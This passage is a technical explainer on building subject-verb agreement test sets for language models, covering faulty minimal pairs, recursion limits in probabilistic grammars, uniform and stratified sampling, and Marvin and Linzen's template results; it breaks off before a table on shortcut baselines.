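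Changing a verb's number does not always make the sentence ungrammatical. For example, if a generator produces "the fish near the boat swims" with "fish" as singular, it labels "the fish near the boat swim" as an error. But "fish" can also be plural, so the second sentence is correct too, and a model that ranks it higher is wrongly penalized.

The structure of a sentence can cause the same problem even when every word is suitable. One of Ginn's grammatical sentences is "the shiny cat punches these rutabagas that kick us and thinks". If the program changes "thinks" to "think", the verb becomes part of the clause about the rutabagas, and the sentence is still one that the grammar can generate. By a rough calculation from the grammar's probabilities, this should affect only a handful of the 2,000 ungrammatical sentences in Ginn's basic data set. It could be more common in the set with deeply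 nested clauses, where the last verb has more places to attach.

The five-rule grammar above has a similar weakness. It generates "the farmer near the pilots that love the dog smiles", in which the pilots love the dog. Changing "love" to "loves" should make the sentence ungrammatical, and under the five rules it does, because they attach a relative clause only to the noun directly before it. But an English reader takes the changed sentence to mean that the farmer loves the dog, so it is still grammatical. The generator can avoid this by changing only the main verb in such sentences, or by not putting a relative clause after a prepositional phrase.

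### Words to leave out

Most faulty pairs come from the vocabulary, and a careful word list prevents them. The main exclusions are these:

| Leave out | Example of a faulty pair | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one form | The fish near the boat swims / swim | "Fish" may be plural |
| Collective nouns | The team near the boat wins / win | Some varieties of English allow both |
| Past-tense verbs | The farmer near the boats walked / walked | The two sentences are identical |
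| Verbs whose plural form is also a past tense | The farmer near the boats hits / hit the wall | "Hit" may be past |
| Coordinated subjects | The singer and songwriter smiles / smile | One person or two |

Whether a collective noun takes a singular or plural verb depends on the variety of English. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English, describes collective nouns as grammatically singular but notes that speakers of standard English prefer a plural verb when they are thinking of the members rather than the group as a unit. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) lists "The team are winning" as British usage. Warstadt and colleagues specify that their sentences are in mainstream American English, which determines what counts as an error in their test, but a model trained on a lot of British text may still prefer "are" because it fits British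 usage.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* took 80 sentences from Wikipedia and changed past-tense verbs to the present by hand before scoring them. Verbs like "hit", "put", "cut" and "read" are riskier than "walked" because their past tense is spelled like their plural present, so the program finds two different forms and nothing appears to be wrong. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) made minimal pairs for 101 languages using UniMorph, a database of word forms that has four entries for "saw", including the past tense of "see" and the plural present of "to saw". If a program changes "the carpenter saws the plank" to "the carpenter saw the plank" to create an agreement error, the result is still grammatical because "saw" can be the past tense of "see".

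Coordinated subjects are difficult because the whole phrase can differ in number from the nouns in it. "The farmer and the pilot" is plural although both nouns are singular. Jumelet and colleagues drop all subjects that contain a conjunction. Ginn's grammar allows "and" only between plural noun phrases, so that the combined subject is always plural, but some of its sentences are still ambiguous. The grammar generates "the cat that kicks the dogs and the birds runs", where the cat kicks both. The supposed error "the cat that kicks the dogs and the birds run" is also grammatical, since the cat and the birds can together be the subject of "run".

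Some verbs make a test pair invalid only in particular constructions, so a word list that is safe for one template may not be safe for another. Marvin and Linzen can use "The bankers knew the officer smiles" because "The bankers knew the officer smile" is ungrammatical. If "saw" or "demanded" replaces "knew", the version with "smile", which is meant to be wrong, becomes correct.

### Checking the pairs

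A parser can check the pairs after generation. It should find at least one analysis of the grammatical sentence and none of the version meant to be ungrammatical. Running the generator's own grammar as a parser is the quickest check, and would catch "these rutabagas that kick us and think". It would miss the examples about the farmer who loves the dog and the cat that runs with the birds, because the grammars that generated them lack the structures that make the supposedly ungrammatical versions correct. It also can't find mistakes in the word list, such as an unmarked "several".

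An independent grammar with wider coverage is better. Linguists wrote the English Resource Grammar by hand, and its lexicon has about 35,000 words. *Going Beneath the Surface* (2019), a study of computer-written image captions, counted a caption as grammatical if this grammar could parse it. The grammar covers around 80 percent of Wikipedia sentences and over 90 percent in collections with shorter sentences and smaller vocabularies. It covered close to 100 percent of the study's own training captions, but it had also generated them, so that figure is not evidence that they were good English.

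A parser's rejection is therefore not proof of an error. *Evaluating Syntactic Properties of Seq2seq Output with a Broad Coverage HPSG* (2018), which applied the same grammar to machine translations, first records which sentences the grammar can parse and then has people judge the ones it can't. In minimal pairs, people should also judge the twins that do parse, since the parser may have found either a normal reading or a far-fetched one. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) generates test sentences with 96 different grammars and drops any item that the system can't parse or generate. It checks only the grammatical sentences this way, because it makes the ungrammatical ones afterwards by replacing a suffix.

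Jumelet and colleagues had over 128,000 pairs, too many to read, so they used statistics to check whether changing the verb creates an error in a given language. They counted how often plural subjects occur with plural verbs in sentences that linguists had annotated. In Dutch, when the subject comes first, the figure is 98.9 percent. In Turkish it is 16.1 percent, because the plural ending on the verb is optional, so they left out the Turkish pairs with plural subjects. The method works for whole languages and constructions, but it would not detect a problem caused by a single word like "fish".

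Human readers can notice such words, but only in the sentences they check. Warstadt and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in five pairs from each of their 67 sets. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4 percent of the pairs. The researchers excluded two further sets that failed the check. Five pairs are only half a percent of each set, which is enough to reveal a template that is wrong throughout, but a sample that small would probably miss an unsuitable noun that appears in one sentence in a hundred.

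Some smaller projects have readers look specifically for supposedly ungrammatical sentences that are in fact correct. Annotators for *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian collection, were told to reject any pair in which both sentences were grammatical. For *TatBLiMP* (2026), a Tatar collection, a native speaker reviews every pair and discards those with the same fault.

Readers also make mistakes. In the BLiMP check, individual participants agreed with the intended answer on only 90.9 percent of the subject-verb pairs. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, add that implausibility may affect the choice between two sentences even when both are equally implausible. One reader's objection is therefore a reason to recheck a pair, not to delete it automatically. If the objection is right, the next step is to find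 the word or rule responsible, because the generator has probably used it in other pairs too.

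## How generators limit recursion and the number of expansions

The grammar with five schematic rules is recursive, so a program that tries to list all its sentences never finishes. A program that picks rules at random normally completes a sentence after a few steps, but if the rules that add phrases are too probable, it can add phrases faster than it completes them and never finish the sentence.

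### When a random derivation ends

The simplest case that can go wrong is a noun phrase that splits in two, as in "the farmer and the pilot":

```
NP → NP and NP     probability p
NP → Det N         probability 1 − p
```

Let x be the probability that a noun phrase eventually turns into words. With probability 1 − p it does so at once. Otherwise it splits, and both of the new noun phrases have to finish:

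```
x = (1 − p) + p × x²
```

The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = (1 − p)/p. To find which one is the probability of finishing, Chi and Geman, in *Estimation of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, let the tree grow one level at a time. At p = 0.6, the probability of finishing is 0.40 within one level, 0.50 within two, 0.55 within three and 0.58 within four, and it never rises above 2/3. At p = 0.4, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.87, and they approach 1. The probability of finishing is always the smaller solution, min(1, (1 − p)/p). At p = 0.6, the program therefore has a one in three chance of running forever on each sentence.

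Booth and Thompson (1973), in *Applying Probability Measures to Abstract Languages*, gave a condition that covers larger grammars. It uses an expectation matrix, with one row and one column for each nonterminal. The entry in row A and column B is the average number of Bs that result from rewriting one A:

```
M(A, B) = Σ (probability of the rule) × (number of Bs on its right side)
```

The sum runs over all the rules for A. The spectral radius of the matrix, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, measures how fast the number of unfinished symbols grows from level to level in the long run. A derivation ends with probability 1 if the radius is below 1, but may go on forever if it is above 1. In the example, the matrix is the single number 2p.

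| p | Spectral radius | Probability of ending | Average number of noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2/3 | infinite |

The average of 5 is the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, with one term for each level of the tree. It counts every noun phrase in the tree, which on average means two that split and three that become a determiner and a noun. For a grammar with several nonterminals, the corresponding sum is I + M + M² + …, where I is the identity matrix. As Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer (2013), in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for criticality of branching processes*, note, this sum is finite exactly when the spectral radius is below 1, and it then equals (I − M)⁻¹. (The same mathematics describes nuclear chain reactions, and they use their algorithm to estimate the critical radius of a ball of plutonium.)

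Booth and Thompson left open what happens when the spectral radius is exactly 1. Stüber (2012), in *Consistency of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, explains that derivations still end with probability 1 if every nonterminal can occur in a derivation from S and can eventually turn into words. The second condition fails if someone forgets the rule NP → Det N in the running grammar. Every noun phrase then produces exactly one more, so the spectral radius is 1 and no derivation ever ends. Even when both conditions hold, a spectral radius of 1 is a bad choice for a generator, because at p = 0.5 almost 2 percent of sentences involve more than a thousand splits.

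The running grammar is safer than the example, because none of its rules puts more than one noun phrase inside another. Ignoring number, its matrix is:

```
        S    NP
S       0    1
NP      0    r
```

Here r is the total probability of the three recursive rules. The eigenvalues are 0 and r, so derivations end with probability 1 whenever r is below 1. Adding a rule such as S → NP VT NP would change the 1 in the top row to a number between 1 and 2 without changing the eigenvalues, because no rule produces an S.

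Sentences can still be longer than the grammar writer expects. If the program chooses among the four schematic rules for noun phrases with equal probability, r is 3/4 and a sentence has four noun phrases on average. But each recursive rule stands for two plain rules, because the inner noun phrase can be singular or plural. If the program instead chooses with equal probability among the seven plain rules for a singular noun phrase, it picks a recursive one six times out of seven, which raises the average to seven noun phrases. Splitting the categories by number therefore makes sentences longer on average, although the set of possible sentences is the same.

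Chi and Geman prove that derivations end with probability 1 if each rule's probability is estimated as its relative frequency in a collection of finite parse trees. In the example, a tree with m simple noun phrases contains m − 1 splits, so splits are always in the minority and the estimate of p is below one half, which is why derivations end.

### Limits in practice

Termination with probability 1 doesn't set a maximum sentence length, and it doesn't help a program that lists every sentence. Most generators therefore add their own limit.

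NLTK's `generate` function lists sentences in a fixed order and takes two optional limits, the maximum tree depth and the maximum number of sentences to return. The program in Bird and Ljunglöf's *Generate sentences from a context-free grammar* (2017), a copy of the NLTK code, shows how the depth limit works. The program starts at S with the chosen number of levels and passes one level fewer to each symbol that a rule introduces, and words need a level too. If a branch runs out of levels before it reaches a word, it returns nothing, and the program drops every sentence that needs that branch.

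NLTK's *Sample usage for generate* applies a depth limit to a grammar of 13 rules. The function returns no sentences at depth 3, since even "the man slept" needs four levels (S, NP, Det and the word "the"). It returns 6 sentences at depth 4, 42 at depth 5 and 114 at depth 6. It also returns 114 with no limit, because the grammar is not recursive. With a different grammar and no limit, the function fails with an error about infinite recursion. That grammar generates only one string, "b b", but it has rules that rewrite A as B and B as A, so the string has infinitely many derivations.

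A grammar writer can also put the limit into the grammar by numbering the nonterminals. The following version allows at most two prepositional phrases (with the singular and plural subscripts left out):

```
S   → NP2 VI
NP2 → Det N | Det N P NP1
NP1 → Det N | Det N P NP0
NP0 → Det N
```

The number in a symbol such as NP2 shows how many more prepositional phrases may follow. NP0 allows none, so the grammar is no longer recursive and any generator or parser can use it without a special setting. Deleting the first option for NP2 and for NP1 leaves only sentences with exactly two prepositional phrases. The drawback is that each level needs another copy of the noun phrase rules.

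A random generator can instead use all the original rules until it reaches the limit, and then only rules that produce no further nonterminals. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* to produce artificial sentences, on which they trained language models before training them on real text. They took the rules and probabilities from parsed newspaper sentences. With the root at depth 0, their program could use any rule down to depth 14, but only the terminating rules at depth 15. Some symbols had no such rule, so the researchers added one with a raw probability of one in a million.

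Veitsman and colleagues say that the limit "slightly shifts" the distribution of sentences. The shift may be larger than that, because the average sentence was about 349 tokens long, many times the length of a newspaper sentence. Chi and Geman's theorem doesn't quite apply, since Veitsman and colleagues left out the rules containing empty elements, which are placeholders for missing words in the parsed text. A phrase that consists only of a placeholder doesn't expand further, so leaving out these rules makes phrases less likely to end, which may explain the length.

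Their result also shows that a limit on depth does not keep sentences short when rules branch. Ten levels of splitting can turn one noun phrase into 1,024. A cap on the number of expansions, meaning the total number of rule applications in a derivation, limits the derivation's size directly. The program counts rule applications and, if the count passes the cap, abandons the derivation and starts again from S.

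Starting again has a side effect on the probabilities. Suppose someone sets p to 0.6 in the splitting example to get deeply nested phrases, and uses a very high cap to discard derivations that never end. A tree with k splits has k + 1 simple noun phrases, so its probability is 0.6^k × 0.4^(k+1). At p = 0.4, the same tree has probability 0.4^k × 0.6^(k+1), which is 1.5 times as large for every k. The finished sentences therefore have the same distribution as at p = 0.4, so they are no more deeply nested, and a third of the attempts are discarded.

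Many programs reject sentences that exceed a word limit, which affects some constructions more than others. In the example grammar, a prepositional phrase such as "near the pilots" adds three words, and a relative clause such as "that the pilots admire" adds four. A limit of ten words therefore allows a subject with two prepositional phrases but not one with two relative clauses.

A softer method is to make each further level of recursion less likely. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) describes a system that learns grammars from parsed sentences. The probability of recursion in the paper's strings of adjectives decays as (1/3)^d with depth d, which a constant one-in-three chance of adding another adjective is enough to produce. Other weights limit relative clauses to about 20 percent of the sentences from the paper's largest grammar. A generator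 can also lower the probability of the recursive rule itself from level to level. If a noun phrase splits into two with probability 0.6 at the top and half as often at each level below, the average number of new noun phrases per old one falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, so the derivation ends with probability 1. However, deep sentences, which are often the ones of interest in agreement tests, become very rare.

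Some researchers avoid recursion, as Marvin and Linzen do in their templates, so that the grammar generates a finite number of sentences. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) studies how far ahead models plan, using sentences of 16 to 67 tokens generated from a layered grammar. Each layer's symbols rewrite only as symbols of the next layer.

Theoretical papers often go further and require every derivation tree to have the same height. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) justifies leaving out recursion by arguing that people rarely nest phrases deeply because their working memory is limited. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) lists the same assumption as a limitation. A fixed height is inconvenient for agreement tests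 because "the farmer smiles" and "the farmer near the pilots smiles" have trees of different heights. The grammar could include both only if its writer padded the shorter tree with extra rules.

### Why the limit must apply to whole derivations

All these methods produce either a complete sentence or nothing, whereas cutting the string of words at a maximum length can leave a fragment. For example, if a program keeps only the first five words of "the farmer near the pilots smiles", the verb is missing and agreement can't be tested.

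Relative clauses cause a worse error, because the result can look usable. Cutting "the farmer that the pilots admire smiles" to six words leaves "the farmer that the pilots admire", which ends in a verb that agrees with "pilots". A script that takes the last word to be the main verb would treat "admires" as the correct form and mark a model wrong for preferring "admire". Deleting the unfinished parts at the limit can also produce ungrammatical sentences, such as "the farmer near smiles".

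Truncation is harmless when it affects only one sentence. Veitsman and colleagues stopped their program at exactly 200 million tokens, which may have cut off the last of about 573,000 sentences.

### Tree depth and embedding depth

A setting such as `depth=6` limits the height of the derivation tree. Agreement researchers usually care about embedding depth, the number of phrases or clauses of the same kind nested inside one another. The relationship between the two depends on the grammar's rules.

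In the running grammar, the rule NP → Det N P NP adds a preposition and a noun phrase in one step, so NLTK's function needs depths of 4, 5 and 6 for zero, one and two prepositional phrases. If the prepositional phrase has its own symbol, as in NP → Det N PP and PP → P NP, each phrase adds two levels, and the depths become 4, 6 and 8. Without a depth limit, the two versions generate the same sentences, but at a depth of 5 only the first allows a prepositional phrase.

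The difference can also favour one construction over another. In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks with an added stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, could learn tasks such as agreement between a subject and an auxiliary verb. Co-author Angluin wrote a sentence sampler (*Source code for formalisms.depth_generate*) whose examples include a small agreement grammar. In that grammar, each further noun phrase adds three levels if it is in a prepositional phrase or is the subject of a relative clause ("that the pilots have admired"), and four if it is the object in a relative clause ("that has admired the pilots"). At Angluin's depth of 15, sentences can have four nested clauses of the first type, which people and networks find harder, but only three of the second.

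Tree depth also treats different kinds of nesting alike. At NLTK's depth of 6, the running grammar generates both of these:

```
the farmer near the pilots behind the dogs smiles
the farmer that the pilots that the dogs love admire smiles
```

The trees have the same height, but the upper sentence has one verb and no embedded clause, while the lower one has three verbs and two center-embedded clauses. To compare results by embedding depth, a researcher should number the nonterminals, with separate numbers for prepositional phrases and clauses, or have the generator record both counts for every sentence.

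### How quickly the numbers grow

Even with a low limit, a small grammar generates more sentences than a test needs. For example, the prepositional part of the running grammar might have two determiners, five nouns and five verbs each for singular and plural, and three prepositions used with both. This gives 2 × 5 = 10 simple noun phrases in the singular and 10 in the plural. Each of these 20 can be the subject of five verbs, so there are 20 × 5 = 100 sentences without a prepositional phrase. Each added prepositional phrase multiplies the number of sentences by 3 × 20 = 60.

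| Prepositional phrases | Sentences with exactly this many | Sentences with at most this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 360,000 | 366,100 |

A third prepositional phrase would add 21.6 million sentences, and a fourth about 1.3 billion. A researcher who needs a thousand test sentences must therefore have a way to choose them.

The first thousand sentences from NLTK's function make a very poor test. In Bird and Ljunglöf's program, the outermost loop runs over the first phrase, so the last word changes fastest and the subject slowest. The first ten sentences of NLTK's example all begin with "the man".

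The problem is much worse with recursion. Suppose the grammar file lists singular before plural and shorter rules before longer ones, and "the", "farmer" and "near" are the first determiner, noun and preposition. Suppose also that the limit is two prepositional phrases. The first 50 sentences combine the ten simple singular subjects with the five verbs, and the next 950 all begin with "the farmer near". Of these thousand sentences, 955 have "the farmer" as their subject, and none contains a plural noun, so none has an attractor. The first plural subject appears in sentence 183,051.

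Shuffling the rules would change which subject dominates, but one subject would still dominate. Listing all 366,100 sentences and picking a thousand at random solves the problem here, but this would not work with four prepositional phrases, where there are over a billion sentences.

### Sampling with counting tables

A program can choose every sentence with equal probability without listing them, if it first counts how many ways there are to complete each choice. Angluin's sampler does this for derivations up to a given depth. In the prepositional grammar, let N(k) be the number of singular noun phrases with at most k prepositional phrases. The number of plural ones is the same. The counts follow from the rules:

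```
N(0) = 10
N(k) = 10 + 10 × 3 × 2 × N(k−1)

N(1) = 10 + 60 × 10  = 610
N(2) = 10 + 60 × 610 = 36,610
```

The 10 at the start of each sum is the number of noun phrases that contain no other noun phrase. The factor of 2 is there because the inner noun phrase can be singular or plural.

To generate a sentence with at most two prepositional phrases, the program first picks singular or plural with equal probability, since the grammar allows equally many sentences of each. Of the 36,610 possible subjects, 10 have no prepositional phrase and 36,600 have at least one, so the program picks the recursive rule with probability 36,600/36,610. For the inner noun phrase, it looks up N(1) and continues with probability 600/610. If it does, the next noun phrase has to stop. The program then fills in the words, each with equal probability. Because every choice is weighted by the number of sentences it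 leads to, all 366,100 sentences are equally likely. Each further level of recursion adds only one row to the table, even when the number of sentences is very large.

(Angluin warns that NLTK's depth is one more than the depth in the sampler, which is an easy way to end up with one level of embedding too few.)

Tables can also fix the size of the tree. Dreyfus, Héam and Kouchnarenko (2013), in *Random Grammar-based Testing for Covering All Non-Terminals*, describe a method for software testing that counts trees with exactly n nodes. When a rule introduces several nonterminals, the program must also divide the remaining nodes among them, and it weights each division by the number of trees it allows. Some sizes are impossible for a given grammar. Their example grammar, which rewrites X as two Xs, as "a" or as "b", has two trees with 2 nodes, none with 3 or 4, and four with 5. A program should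 check that the count is not zero before generating a tree.

Both methods count derivations, which is the same as counting sentences only if the grammar is unambiguous. *Non-redundant random generation algorithms for weighted context-free languages* (2012) defines an unambiguous grammar as one in which each string has a unique derivation. The splitting rule NP → NP and NP makes a grammar ambiguous. "The farmer and the pilot and the dog" has two derivations, depending on which "and" comes from the first split, so it would come up twice as often as it should. The five-rule grammar is unambiguous because the next word or two always determine the rule. After a determiner and noun, a preposition leads to one rule, "that" plus a verb to another, "that" plus a determiner to a third, and anything else means the noun phrase has ended.

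### Why equal probability is not enough

A uniform sample reflects the proportions of the full set, so it includes few sentences of the rare kinds. Of the 366,100 sentences, 98.3 percent have exactly two prepositional phrases. In a uniform sample of a thousand, only about 16 sentences would have one prepositional phrase, and there is a 76 percent chance that every sentence would have at least one. Dreyfus and colleagues describe the same weakness in random software testing, where rare cases can go untested. They correct it by first choosing a nonterminal that must appear and then sampling uniformly from the trees that contain it.

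The natural remedy for agreement tests is stratified sampling, which divides the sentences into groups, or strata, and draws a set number from each. The following table compares the results of different methods in the prepositional grammar with a limit of two. In the rows for forcing and rejection, the generator adds a prepositional phrase to a noun phrase half the time.

| Method | No prepositional phrase | One | Two |
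|---|---|---|---|
| Force a stop at the limit | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Reject sentences over the limit | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Uniform over all sentences | 0.03% | 1.6% | 98.3% |
| Equal strata | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Average accuracy would differ from row to row, even for the same model and grammar. Suppose a model is right on every sentence with no prepositional phrase, 90 percent of those with one and 60 percent of those with two. Its average would be about 91 percent with rejection, 87.5 percent with forcing, 83 percent with equal strata and 60.5 percent with uniform sampling. Reporting accuracy separately for each stratum avoids having to choose one of these averages.

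The number of attractors needs to be balanced as well as embedding depth. If each noun is equally likely to be singular or plural, a quarter of the sentences with a singular subject and two prepositional phrases have no attractor, half have one and a quarter have two. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* instead has equally many items for each number of attractors.

A stratum can also contain too few sentences. The grammar above generates only 100 sentences without a prepositional phrase, so sampling several hundred without repeats would require a larger vocabulary. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *RELIC*, which tests whether language models can tell if a given grammar generates a given string. They aimed for ten grammatical strings of each length from 1 to 50 for each of 200 random grammars, but some grammars have too few strings of a given length. They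 therefore report the share of the target that each grammar could supply, which was over 90 percent for most grammars.

Grouping sentences by length cannot replace grouping them by depth, since a sentence can be long without being deeply nested. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) lengthens some strings without adding recursion and others by nesting them further, and reports that language models have trouble with depth rather than with length alone. In the running grammar, adjectives would add length without adding depth. "The old farmer near the tall young pilots smiles" has one prepositional phrase but is as long as a sentence with two and no adjectives. Such sentences let a researcher check whether errors come from the extra words or from the extra phrase.

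## 2016 to 2020: from corpus sentences to generated test suites

Elman's experiments left open whether a recurrent network could learn agreement from ordinary text, where difficult sentences are rare. Linzen and colleagues studied this question in 2016 using sentences from Wikipedia. In 2018, Marvin and Linzen switched to sentences generated from templates, and several other groups had extended their method by 2020.

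### Agreement in Wikipedia

The first tests used real text because the aim was to find out what a network can learn from it, and because test cases were easy to collect. A program finds a present-tense verb, records whether it is singular or plural, and cuts the sentence off just before it. The network then has to predict the verb's number from the remaining words. Nobody has to identify the subject, because the verb form the writer used is the correct answer.

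Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million sentences this way. They trained an LSTM with only 50 hidden units on 9 percent of them and kept 90 percent for testing, so the test set would contain enough examples of rare constructions. They used a parser only to sort the test sentences, for instance by number of attractors.

This network had an advantage because it was trained on the task they tested. To see what a network learns from text alone, they also trained a language model, an LSTM of the same size, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two verb forms. They also tested a Google language model with about a billion parameters on a sample of the sentences. The table shows the error rates.

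| Network | All sentences | One attractor | Four attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained to predict verb number | 0.83% | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| LSTM language model | 6.78% | 32.6% | worse than guessing |
| Google language model | not tested | 28.5% | worse than always choosing the singular |

The LSTM trained on verb number also made more errors when the sentence had a relative clause. With one attractor, its error rate was 3.2 percent without a relative clause, 9.9 percent with one introduced by a word such as "that", and 25 percent when that word was left out, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". A simple recurrent network like Elman's made about twice as many errors as the LSTM overall.

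Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network needs more direct training than next-word prediction to learn agreement, but later work contradicted this. Kuncoro and colleagues found that LSTM language models do learn these dependencies if they have enough capacity. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tested their own LSTM language model on a sample of the same sentences, and it did almost as well as the network trained on verb number. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Google's model was much larger than theirs and did far worse. Gulordava and colleagues credit careful tuning, but they did not establish which settings made the difference.

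### Sentences without meaning

A model can choose the right verb in real text without using sentence structure. Gulordava and colleagues give the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", where a model only needs to have learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. They therefore tested models on nonce sentences, which are grammatical but have words chosen without regard to meaning.

Gulordava et al. (2018) started from treebanks, collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. They kept sentences with at least three words between the two words that agree, and made nine nonce versions of each by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".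 The second verb still has to be singular, but the meaning of the sentence no longer helps a model choose that form.

In English, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 81.0 percent on the original sentences to 74.1 percent on the nonce versions. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences in its training text, fell from 63.4 to 43.4 percent. Gulordava and colleagues also tested people on the Italian sentences. People's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 88.4 percent, and the LSTM's fell from 92.1 to 85.5 percent. Because these drops are similar, they are not evidence that the LSTM depended on meaning more than people do.

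The English figures rest on only 41 original sentences, so each one accounts for 2.4 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 81 percent is about 12 points either way. When a clause stood between subject and verb, accuracy fell from 89.6 percent on the originals to 68.7 percent on the nonce versions, but when the second of two joined verbs had to agree, it rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low score on the joined-verb originals to ambiguous cases such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" counts as an error but could also be a noun ("any questions or needs"). Their replacement procedure avoided most such words, which made the nonce versions easier.

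### Why researchers began to generate sentences

The 41 sentences are an example of how few suitable sentences a corpus can yield. Wikipedia is large enough to contain sentences with three or four attractors, but researchers need an automatic parser to find them. Marvin and Linzen point out that parsers make more mistakes on complex sentences, which are the ones researchers want to test. If the parser picks the wrong noun as the subject, the sentence ends up in the wrong group. Checking the parses by hand avoids this but leaves too few sentences.

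Real sentences also differ in many ways at once. Linzen and colleagues found that their networks predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", although the sentence has no plural noun. They suspect that the networks treated "drives" as a plural noun, as in "hard drives". An error like this reveals little about how the networks handle relative clauses, and a grammar writer can prevent it by leaving "drives" out of the word list.

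Linzen and colleagues had already written their own sentences for one analysis. They compared beginnings such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy", which differ in one word but require different verb forms. The network trained on verb number made no errors on the 40 beginnings of the first kind and three errors on the 40 of the second kind. Marvin and Linzen extended this approach to a whole test set.

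### Marvin and Linzen's templates

The non-recursive template that Marvin and Linzen use for simple agreement looks like this in the singular:

```
Simple agreement → D MS MV
D  → the
MS → author | pilot | …
MV → laughs | smiles | …
```

D stands for determiner, MS for main subject and MV for main verb. The program generates every combination. Separate templates for people and things prevent sentences such as "the apple laughs", so the generated sentences are reasonably plausible, though artificial.

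Marvin and Linzen report that their data set has about 350,000 pairs, including some that test reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and words such as "ever". That figure probably counts sentences rather than pairs. Ten subjects and seven verbs make 70 singular pairs and 70 plural pairs, or 280 sentences, which matches the number in their results table. If so, about 126,000 pairs test agreement.

They tested a 5-gram model and two LSTMs, all trained on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia. The second LSTM also learned from an annotated corpus to predict a "supertag" for each word, a label that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. They also asked 100 people online which sentence in each pair was more acceptable, and excluded 16 who made more than one error on ten very easy pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the correct verb first in each example.

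| Construction | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs/laugh | 79 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Sentential complement | The bankers knew the officer smiles/smile | 79 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Short verb coordination | The senator smiles and laughs/laugh | 51 | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| Long verb coordination | The pilot writes in a journal every day and enjoys/enjoy playing tennis with colleagues | 50 | 61 | 81 | 82 |
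| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles/smile | 50 | 57 | 69 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile/smiles | 50 | 56 | 74 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| The same without "that" | The farmer the parents love swims/swim | 50 | 52 | 52 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love/loves swims | 50 | 84 | 89 | 78 |
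| The same without "that" | The farmer the parents love/loves swims | 50 | 71 | 81 | 79 |

The 5-gram model did not reach 100 percent even on "The author laughs", because some subject-verb pairs never occurred in its training text. For those pairs, it chose the more common verb form. Its scores of 50 percent elsewhere are useful evidence that short word sequences are not enough to identify the correct verb form.

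Both LSTMs did well when the verb was close to its subject. Their accuracy dropped much more than people's over longer distances. The supertags helped with most of the longer dependencies, but barely helped with object relative clauses.

### What the LSTM did with object relative clauses

The LSTM was not guessing, although guessing would also produce a score of 50 percent. Marvin and Linzen also give the accuracy for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The next table converts their figures for "The author that the minister likes laughs" and its variants into the percentage of pairs in which the LSTM gave the version with the singular verb a higher probability. The correct figure would be 100 when the main subject is singular and 0 when it is plural.

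| Main subject | Subject of the clause | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| author | minister | 83 | 77 | 96 |
| authors | minister | 82 | 47 | 23 |
| author | ministers | 51 | 30 | 90 |
| authors | ministers | 50 | 27 | 20 |

Changing "author" to "authors" moved the LSTM's figure by one point, although the verb has to agree with this noun. Changing "minister" to "ministers", which should make no difference, moved it by more than 30 points. The LSTM's choice of verb therefore depended on the nearer noun and a general bias toward the singular, and hardly at all on the number of the main subject. The main subject's number had some effect on the LSTM with supertags, but mainly when the nearer noun was singular. In people's answers, the main subject's number made a difference of about 70 points.

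The LSTM's results on prepositional phrases were also very uneven. It was right in 8 percent of pairs like "The author next to the security guards smiles/smile" and in practically all pairs with two plural nouns, with an overall accuracy of 57 percent.

The verb inside the relative clause, as in "the parents love", comes directly after its subject. Both LSTMs did better than people on this verb when the sentence included "that". People were right 94 percent of the time when both nouns were singular and 72 to 76 percent of the time otherwise. Marvin and Linzen suggest that people confuse the two nouns because both are subjects, whereas the LSTMs' errors depend more on which noun is closer. The LSTMs' higher score is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, because agreeing with the nearest noun is always right in this position.

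### Which shortcuts each construction exposes

One can calculate in advance what a model would score if it followed a simple shortcut instead of the agreement rule. The table assumes that all four combinations of singular and plural are equally common among the items. The constructions are the prepositional phrase (PP), the sentential complement, the subject relative clause (SRC), and the main and inner verbs of a sentence with an object relative clause (ORC).

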